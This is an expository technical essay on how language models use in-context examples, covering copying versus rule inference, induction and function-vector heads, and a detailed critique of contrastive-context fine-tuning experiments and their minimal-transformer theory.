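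Like the copy rate, the share of errors that match a label in the prompt should be compared with a floor, the share expected by chance. On vowel counting, the share for Llama-3-8B was 50% with two examples and 79% with four. If the counts run from 1 to 8 and every example has a different label, a model that picks evenly among the seven wrong numbers when it is wrong would match a label on 2/7 (29%) of its errors with two examples and 4/7 (57%) with four. Llama-3-8B is above the floor both times, but most of the increase comes from having more labels to match.

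Pruned models could still copy when copying was the task. On tests that require finding and repeating facts from long texts, an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 model scored 98.4% before pruning and 98.2% after. But pruning raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 12% in Llama-3-8B and by less than 2% in most other models.

### What induction heads do

Research on attention heads gives a more specific account of copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated text. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the prompt, then when A appears again, the head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. In small models, two heads in different layers do this together. The first stores the preceding token's identity at each position. The second attends to a position whose stored token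 matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

Researchers usually find induction heads with random text, which a model can't predict from stored knowledge. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens. At each token in the second copy, they measure the share of a head's attention that goes to the token that came next in the first copy. The head's induction score is the average of these shares.

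A high score doesn't show that a head can find the right example in a labelled prompt. In the shop's prompt, the same arrow comes before every label, so a head that matches only the current token would match every earlier arrow and could copy the label after any of them, which is blind copying. To pick the late-parcel example, the model must also compare the messages, which share few words.

The attention pattern also doesn't show that a head promotes copying. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) examined the ten heads that scored highest for this pattern in one of its models, and found that six of them lowered the probability of the repeated token.

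### Do induction heads show that a model uses its examples?

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether encouraging induction heads improves learning from examples. They trained some models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and others with the same amount of computation on ordinary text mixed with short copying exercises. Each exercise contained 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same or reverse order. The exercises were frequent at first and gradually disappeared.

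In the two smaller model sizes, the exercises made induction heads, which are a sign of copying, appear in earlier layers and somewhat increased their number. But the models' accuracy on standard tests with examples in the prompt hardly changed, and they did not improve consistently on simple tasks such as capitalising words.

The researchers then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer. Since each layer has at most 24 heads, their "top 2%" is one head per layer. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the simple tasks, with the effect of removing the same number of random heads in brackets.

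| Parameters | Ordinary text only | With same-order copying exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −4.9% (+7.3%) |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) |
| 1 billion | −19.5% (−4.0%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |

Removing induction heads harmed models trained only on ordinary text the most. Sabry and Belz conclude that a mechanism can be visible without being "load-bearing", that is, without the model's performance depending on it. They attribute this to the exercises creating several interchangeable heads, so that others could take over when one was removed.

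This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Removing random heads from the smallest ordinary model raised accuracy by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. At 1 billion parameters, the ordinary model did best on the simple tasks but also had earlier and stronger induction heads than the others, so that comparison doesn't show that performance is separate from induction heads. The exercises also replaced some ordinary text and made every model worse at predicting such text, which may have cancelled out a benefit. Still, the results at the two smaller sizes are a clear reason not to treat more induction heads as evidence that a model uses examples better.

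Yin and Steinhardt found that another kind of head, the function-vector head, mattered more in 12 existing models. These heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the antonym". To find them, the researchers record a head's average activity on correctly labelled prompts and insert it into prompts with shuffled labels. A head scores highly if this makes the right answer more probable.

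Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy considerably. Removing induction heads also seemed to do harm, but some heads belonged to both groups. When the researchers spared the strongest function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found that removing function-vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads on tasks with a few examples, but in two of its three models, induction heads mattered more for predicting tokens late in a long text.

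Şahin and colleagues discouraged copying from the start of training. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text, but one received no training signal from tokens that it could predict by repeating an earlier sequence. That model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the other's. Among tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a capital city, 21 showed a statistically clear difference between the models, and the model discouraged from copying did better on 13 of them. When the researchers excluded the correct answer from the examples, it did better on 24 of 25.

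These results suggest that a model can learn to produce new answers from examples without first becoming good at copying. But when the answer was one of a few labels in the prompt, the model did much worse than the ordinary model, with 16% accuracy against 64% on sentiment and 7% against 35% on news topics. Guessing between two sentiment labels would give 50%, so the model probably failed to produce a valid label on many queries. Some copying is necessary if a shop wants the model to use its own department names.

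Counting induction heads doesn't measure how well a model copies either. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a purpose-built copying component copied better than ordinary models, even though they had only 4 induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15.

### What internal evidence adds to a behavioural test

Suppose the shop's model answers "delivery" to a message about a late parcel, and the prompt contains 30 examples. The model may have copied the label of the closest message or inferred a rule from many of them. If the shop has access to the model's internals, it can block attention from the answer position to that label. A large fall in the probability of "delivery" would indicate that the answer depended on that label. A small fall would be harder to interpret, because the model could still copy the label from another delivery example or infer a rule from the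 remaining examples.

A company that uses a commercial model usually can't do patching, but it can delete the closest example. In Yang and colleagues' tests, deletion raised the margin by 3.3 nats in Pythia-2.8B and lowered it by 0.2 in Qwen3-8B, so deletion also distinguished a model that depended on the example from one that didn't. Patching adds the most when the question is whether a model registered the query but failed to construct the answer, because deletion can't show this.

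Internal tests can also show whether suppressing a mechanism has the intended effect. When Yang and colleagues disrupted the 16 strongest induction heads in Pythia-2.8B, the model wrote combinations from the prompt on 56% of queries instead of 81%, and combinations missing from the prompt on 11% instead of 5%. Those heads helped the model copy, but disrupting them only slightly improved its ability to combine endings.

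No single intervention can show whether a model that writes wug-or-nak has used a rule. Blocking may show that the model depends on the definitions of "big" and "many", but a model that looked up each word and joined the results would produce the same evidence. Whether to call this procedure a rule then depends on how widely it works. The shop can test that by changing the wording, the number of parts to combine and the order in which they appear.

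## A worked case: models fine-tuned with examples in the prompt

A shop that fine-tunes a model on its old messages can show each message alone in the training prompt, or put other labelled examples before it, as its software will do in use. Malu and colleagues tested how this choice affects the way a model uses examples after training. They measured accuracy, ran their three probes during training and looked at individual outputs.

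### Four ways to build the training prompts

The researchers fine-tuned four open models: Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). For translation, they used 50,000 sentence pairs each for German, Hindi, Lithuanian and Tamil. They tested each model in each language on general sentences and on specialised ones, such as medical, legal or religious texts, for a total of 32 comparisons. Further tests covered SQL queries and semantic parsing, which turns a request in Spanish, German or French into a structured command.

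They compared four kinds of training:

| Training | Examples before each training query |
|---|---|
| No examples | None |
| Random | Drawn at random from the training data |
| Similar | The ones most similar to the query |
| Mixed | Random and similar ones, and sometimes a paraphrase of the query |

In the three kinds with examples, the number of examples varied randomly from zero to five.

In mixed training, which the researchers call Contrastive-Context, p controls the balance between random and similar examples, and ε controls how often an example is a paraphrase of the query, paired with the query's own correct output. If the query is a complaint about a late parcel, one prompt might hold three unrelated messages, while another might hold a paraphrase of the complaint beside messages about a kettle and a refund. A model that always ignores the examples, or always copies one, can't do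 well on both prompts.

For similar training, the researchers also kept only the training sentences whose average cosine similarity to their examples was above 0.5. The model was therefore trained on a narrower set of sentences, which could by itself make it worse at translating unusual ones.

### Accuracy at different levels of similarity

The examples in the test prompts ranged from unrelated ones to a paraphrase of the query with the correct output, which imitates a correction from a user. Malu and colleagues grouped the prompts by how similar the closest example was to the query: low (below 0.33), medium (0.33 to 0.67) and high (above 0.67). They measured translation accuracy with COMET.

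| Training | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Better than the untuned model | Worse than the untuned model in almost all comparisons |
| Random | Better than similar training | Worse than training with no examples |
| Similar | Worst of the four | Worse than the untuned model in almost all comparisons |
| Mixed | Close to the best | Among the best |

The most surprising result was that models trained with random examples in the prompt gained less from a helpful example than models trained without any examples. The random training examples were almost never useful, so the models had probably learned to ignore them.

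The SQL results fit this explanation. Similar training did no harm at low similarity, apparently because the pool of examples was small and the nearest ones were often not very similar. Mixed training did best at every level of similarity. In semantic parsing, similar training did worse than random and mixed training at low and medium similarity, and random training did worst at high similarity.

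Mixed training wasn't always better than similar training. In an artificial task with sequences of letters, similar training did better at low and medium similarity, and mixed training did better only when the examples were very similar.

The accuracy results don't show why a model fails or succeeds. At low similarity, a model may do badly because it copies unrelated labels, because the examples distract it in some other way, or because it has learned less about translation. At high similarity, the correct translation is one of the labels in the prompt, so a model can succeed by either matched copying or label-constrained recall.

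Mixed training also had an advantage in the high-similarity test, because it was the only kind of training that included paraphrases labelled with the correct output. That advantage is a good reason to use mixed training if users will supply such corrections, but it is weaker evidence that the model has learned a general ability to judge which examples are relevant.

### What the probe curves add

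The probes can help choose between these explanations. The researchers ran them repeatedly during training on several combinations of model and task, and found these patterns:

| Score | Random | Similar | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-weights | Rises | Lower than the others | Rises, slightly behind random |
| In-context | Falls | Stays steady or rises | Stays steady or rises |
| Copy | Falls | Higher than the others | Falls |

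All three scores have known faults, but a fault undermines a conclusion only if it could have produced the same pattern.

The copy score is flawed because it tends to rise as a model translates better. Random and mixed training made the models better translators, so this flaw would have raised their copy scores, but the scores fell. The flaw therefore doesn't undermine the conclusion that these models relied less on the labels of unrelated examples.

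The higher copy score after similar training is harder to interpret. Better translation probably didn't cause it, because these models translated worst when the examples were unrelated. Label-constrained recall could explain it, though. In similar training, the labels often share content with the correct output, so a model may learn to look for the label that best fits the query. Such a model would pick the correct output in the shuffled prompt and get the maximum copy score. The result shows that these models relied more on the labels, but not that they copied blindly. Replacing the correct output with an unrelated label and changing the order would help show whether they did.

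The in-context score also rises when a model translates better, so better translation can't explain why the score fell during random training. The fall is also consistent with the poor accuracy at high similarity. The other models' steady or rising scores are weaker evidence, because better stored knowledge could produce them. For mixed training, the high accuracy when a paraphrase was present is more convincing.

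For models fine-tuned with similar examples in the prompt, the in-context score and the accuracy results seem to conflict. The score suggests that these models kept their ability to use a close example, but at high similarity they usually did worse than the untuned model. The two measures should agree, because both depend mainly on how well the output matches the correct translation. The probe curves cover only some of the models and tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

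The low in-weights score after similar training shows that unrelated examples changed these models' answers more. It doesn't show that their weights stored less about translation, because the examples could have distracted the models, as Malu and colleagues accept. Measuring accuracy with no examples would help distinguish these explanations. If a model translates well without examples but badly with unrelated ones, the examples are distracting it.

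### What the two copied sentences add

The copied Tamil and Lithuanian translations in the appendix are much clearer evidence of blind copying than the copy score, because each repeats a whole label that is wrong for its query. But two selected cases can't show how often this happens. For each language, the researchers could have counted how many of the 1,012 general test sentences produced an exact copy of a label in the prompt, and compared the counts across the four kinds of training. Even a count of zero would have put the likely rate below about 0.3%.

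*Training In-Context and In-Weights Mixtures Via Contrastive Context Sampling*, the April 2026 version of the paper, claims that prompts with only similar examples reduce in-context learning to copying labels "without regard to relevance". The later version says that copying "mildly rises", which fits the evidence better. The paper also notes that training with similar examples may not consistently increase copying on real data, because many queries don't have five close neighbours.

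Malu and colleagues suggest that the untuned model did well on the letter task because it blindly copied outputs from examples that shared letters with the query in the same positions. By their own definition this copying isn't blind, because which output the model copies depends on how similar the example's input is to the query.

### A minimal transformer

The April version also offers a theory of why the training prompts matter. It describes a very small transformer that predicts a number instead of a sentence. The prediction mixes a stored prediction f, which comes from the weights, with the individual labels in the prompt and their average ȳ. With three examples:

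```
prediction = a₀·f + a₁·y₁ + a₂·y₂ + a₃·y₃ + a₄·ȳ
```

The weights a₀ to a₄ add up to 1. To find them, the network gives each source a raw score and divides it by the total:

```
stored prediction:  1
label i:            exp(θ₁·simᵢ + θ₂)
average label:      exp(θ₃·(sim₁ + sim₂ + sim₃) + θ₂)
```

Here simᵢ is the similarity between the query and example i. Of the three parameters set by training, θ₁ controls how much each example's similarity matters, θ₂ controls how much the network uses the prompt, and θ₃ controls how the average label responds to the total similarity.

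Suppose the similarities are 1, 0 and 0, and θ₁ is 10, θ₂ is −5 and θ₃ is 0. The near label has a raw score of e⁵, or 148.4. The other two labels and the average each have a raw score of e⁻⁵, or 0.007. The near label's weight is therefore 148.4 / (148.4 + 3 × 0.007 + 1) = 0.993. If all three similarities are zero, the stored prediction has a weight of 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.007) = 0.974. The network uses a close example when there is one and otherwise relies on its stored prediction.

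Other parameters lead to different strategies:

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Weights with similarities 1, 0, 0 | Weights with similarities 0, 0, 0 | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | Near label 0.993 | Stored prediction 0.974 | Matched copying, with recall as a fallback |
| 0 | −5 | Stored prediction 0.974 | Stored prediction 0.974 | Recall from weights |
| 0 | 5 | Three labels and their average, about 0.25 each | Three labels and their average, about 0.25 each | Blind copying |

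In the last row, the weights are the same whatever the similarities. With example labels of 6, 0 and 3 (average 3) and a stored prediction of 5, the network in that row predicts about 3.0 even when the example labelled 6 is nearly identical to the query. The network in the first row predicts 5.99 for that query, and 4.95 when none of the examples is similar to the query.

Training with examples that all resemble the query could fail to teach matched copying, because all their labels are close to the right answer. The networks in the first and third rows then make almost the same prediction, so training barely favors the one that compares inputs. If all the examples are random, the network can do well by ignoring them, as in the second row. Mixing prompts that have one close example with prompts that have no close example favors the network in the first row.

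The theory also suggests why similar training might weaken stored knowledge. The signal that corrects an error in the stored prediction is proportional to a₀², where a₀ is the stored prediction's weight. When the weight is 0.974, a₀² is about 0.95. When a close example reduces the weight to 0.0067, a₀² is about 0.00004, roughly 20,000 times smaller. Training therefore corrects the stored prediction mostly on prompts in which the examples don't help.

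The theory doesn't prove that real models behave this way. Malu and colleagues show that training could settle at these extremes, but not that it will reach them. One step of their argument is also doubtful. They assume a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the correct output can change as the input changes. This limits the error from copying a nearby label, but they also use it to show that copying a distant label must cause a large error. An ordinary Lipschitz condition can't show that, because two very different inputs may have the same output. Also, a language model can't average three German sentences the way the small network averages three numbers.

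### Does the mixture have to be inside each prompt?

The theory makes a stronger, testable prediction about training that combines prompts containing only random examples with prompts containing only similar ones. A network trained this way could learn to use the average label when total similarity is high and its stored prediction when total similarity is low. With θ₁ at 0, θ₂ at −5 and θ₃ at 10, it does well on both kinds of prompt. But when only one of three examples is close, it gives the average label a weight of 0.993 and predicts about 3 instead of 6. To prevent this, training would need prompts that mix close and unrelated examples.

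The translation results don't support that requirement. The combination of all-random and all-similar prompts did as well as mixed training at low and medium similarity. It did worse at high similarity, but it also lacked paraphrases, and the two methods performed equally well when Malu and colleagues removed the paraphrases from mixed training. They suggest that the retrieved examples already differed in similarity, so even the all-similar prompts contained some contrast. That is plausible, but if it is true of most real data, a company could use the simpler method and add paraphrases.

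Without paraphrases, accuracy fell at high similarity, and without similar examples from the training data, it fell at medium similarity. Varying p and ε between 0.1 and 0.5 made little difference. The researchers mostly trained small sets of weights added to the attention layers. Training more of the network improved accuracy but did not change the overall pattern.

When the researchers added paraphrases of every training query to the pool and always retrieved the most similar examples, the model did well when the prompt's examples were similar to the query but much worse when they were not. Besides paraphrases, models apparently need training on prompts that contain no close example.

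A missing comparison would test whether training prompts need to contrast close examples with unrelated ones. The paraphrasing model already wrote five versions of each sentence, so some training prompts could contain all five, each with the same correct output. Adding these to the all-random and all-similar prompts would provide paraphrases without mixing close and unrelated examples in one prompt. If the resulting model did as well as the one trained on mixed prompts when tested with one close example and several unrelated ones, contrast within training prompts would be unnecessary.

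### How repetition in training affects copying

A paraphrase with the correct output is a form of repetition, and several groups have studied how repetition affects models trained from scratch. Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that image models were more likely to learn from their context when similar items appeared in clusters, a pattern called burstiness. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that whether induction heads formed in models trained on text depended strongly on how often pairs of words recurred in the same context and how reliably the first word predicted the second. No induction heads formed when the training contexts had 16 tokens or fewer.

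Repetition can speed up learning but also teach the wrong strategy. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025), small transformers read a list of paired symbols and then had to name the partner of one symbol. This ability appeared up to four times sooner when the relevant pair was repeated in the context, and up to twice as soon when the same queries were repeated across training prompts. But if the relevant pair appears two or more times, a network can succeed by choosing the most frequent partner, without comparing symbols. Networks trained with too much repetition did badly when nothing was repeated. Similar training creates much the same problem, because several strategies give the right answer but only one works on other prompts.

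One repeated item in the context may be enough to teach a network in-context learning. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, trained networks on sequences of eight labelled images followed by a query image. With photographs and textures, the networks learned to use the context when it included exact copies of the query image, but not when it included other images from the query's class instead. With handwritten characters, a single copy among the eight images was enough. Exact copies also reduced the later loss of in-context learning that Singh and colleagues studied.

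Bratulić and colleagues argue that exact copies make the comparison easy, so the network can first learn which label belongs to which image. A prompt with one copy and seven unrelated images also resembles Malu and colleagues' prompts with one paraphrase, and 10% of the training sequences had no matching image. However, Bratulić and colleagues used images and recordings of brain activity. In text, exact copies might teach a model to match only the wording, so paraphrases could be better.

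The amount of repetition also affects stored knowledge. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) studied language models that compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory. After training only on copying long passages, one model reproduced passages of 4,096 tokens with 99.8% accuracy when given the correct preceding words at each step. But its accuracy at predicting the next token without having seen the passage fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. Less repetition worked better. Repeating sentences at a rate of 10% during the last fifth of training raised accuracy at extracting facts from documents by an average of 10.9 percentage points and only slightly worsened general language modelling.

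Removing the training signal for copying has the opposite effect. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the study discussed in the previous section, adds a control for the amount of training signal. After 5,000 training steps, an ordinary model repeated random tokens with 93.7% accuracy, while a model that received no signal from copyable tokens reached 13.3%. When the researchers instead removed the signal from the same number of randomly chosen tokens, accuracy was 93.5%, so the loss of copying depended on which tokens lost their signal.

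At the end of training, the model discouraged from copying averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 tasks that require a new answer, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. When the examples never included the right answer, the model discouraged from copying averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, so part of the ordinary model's accuracy had come from repeating answers in the prompt.
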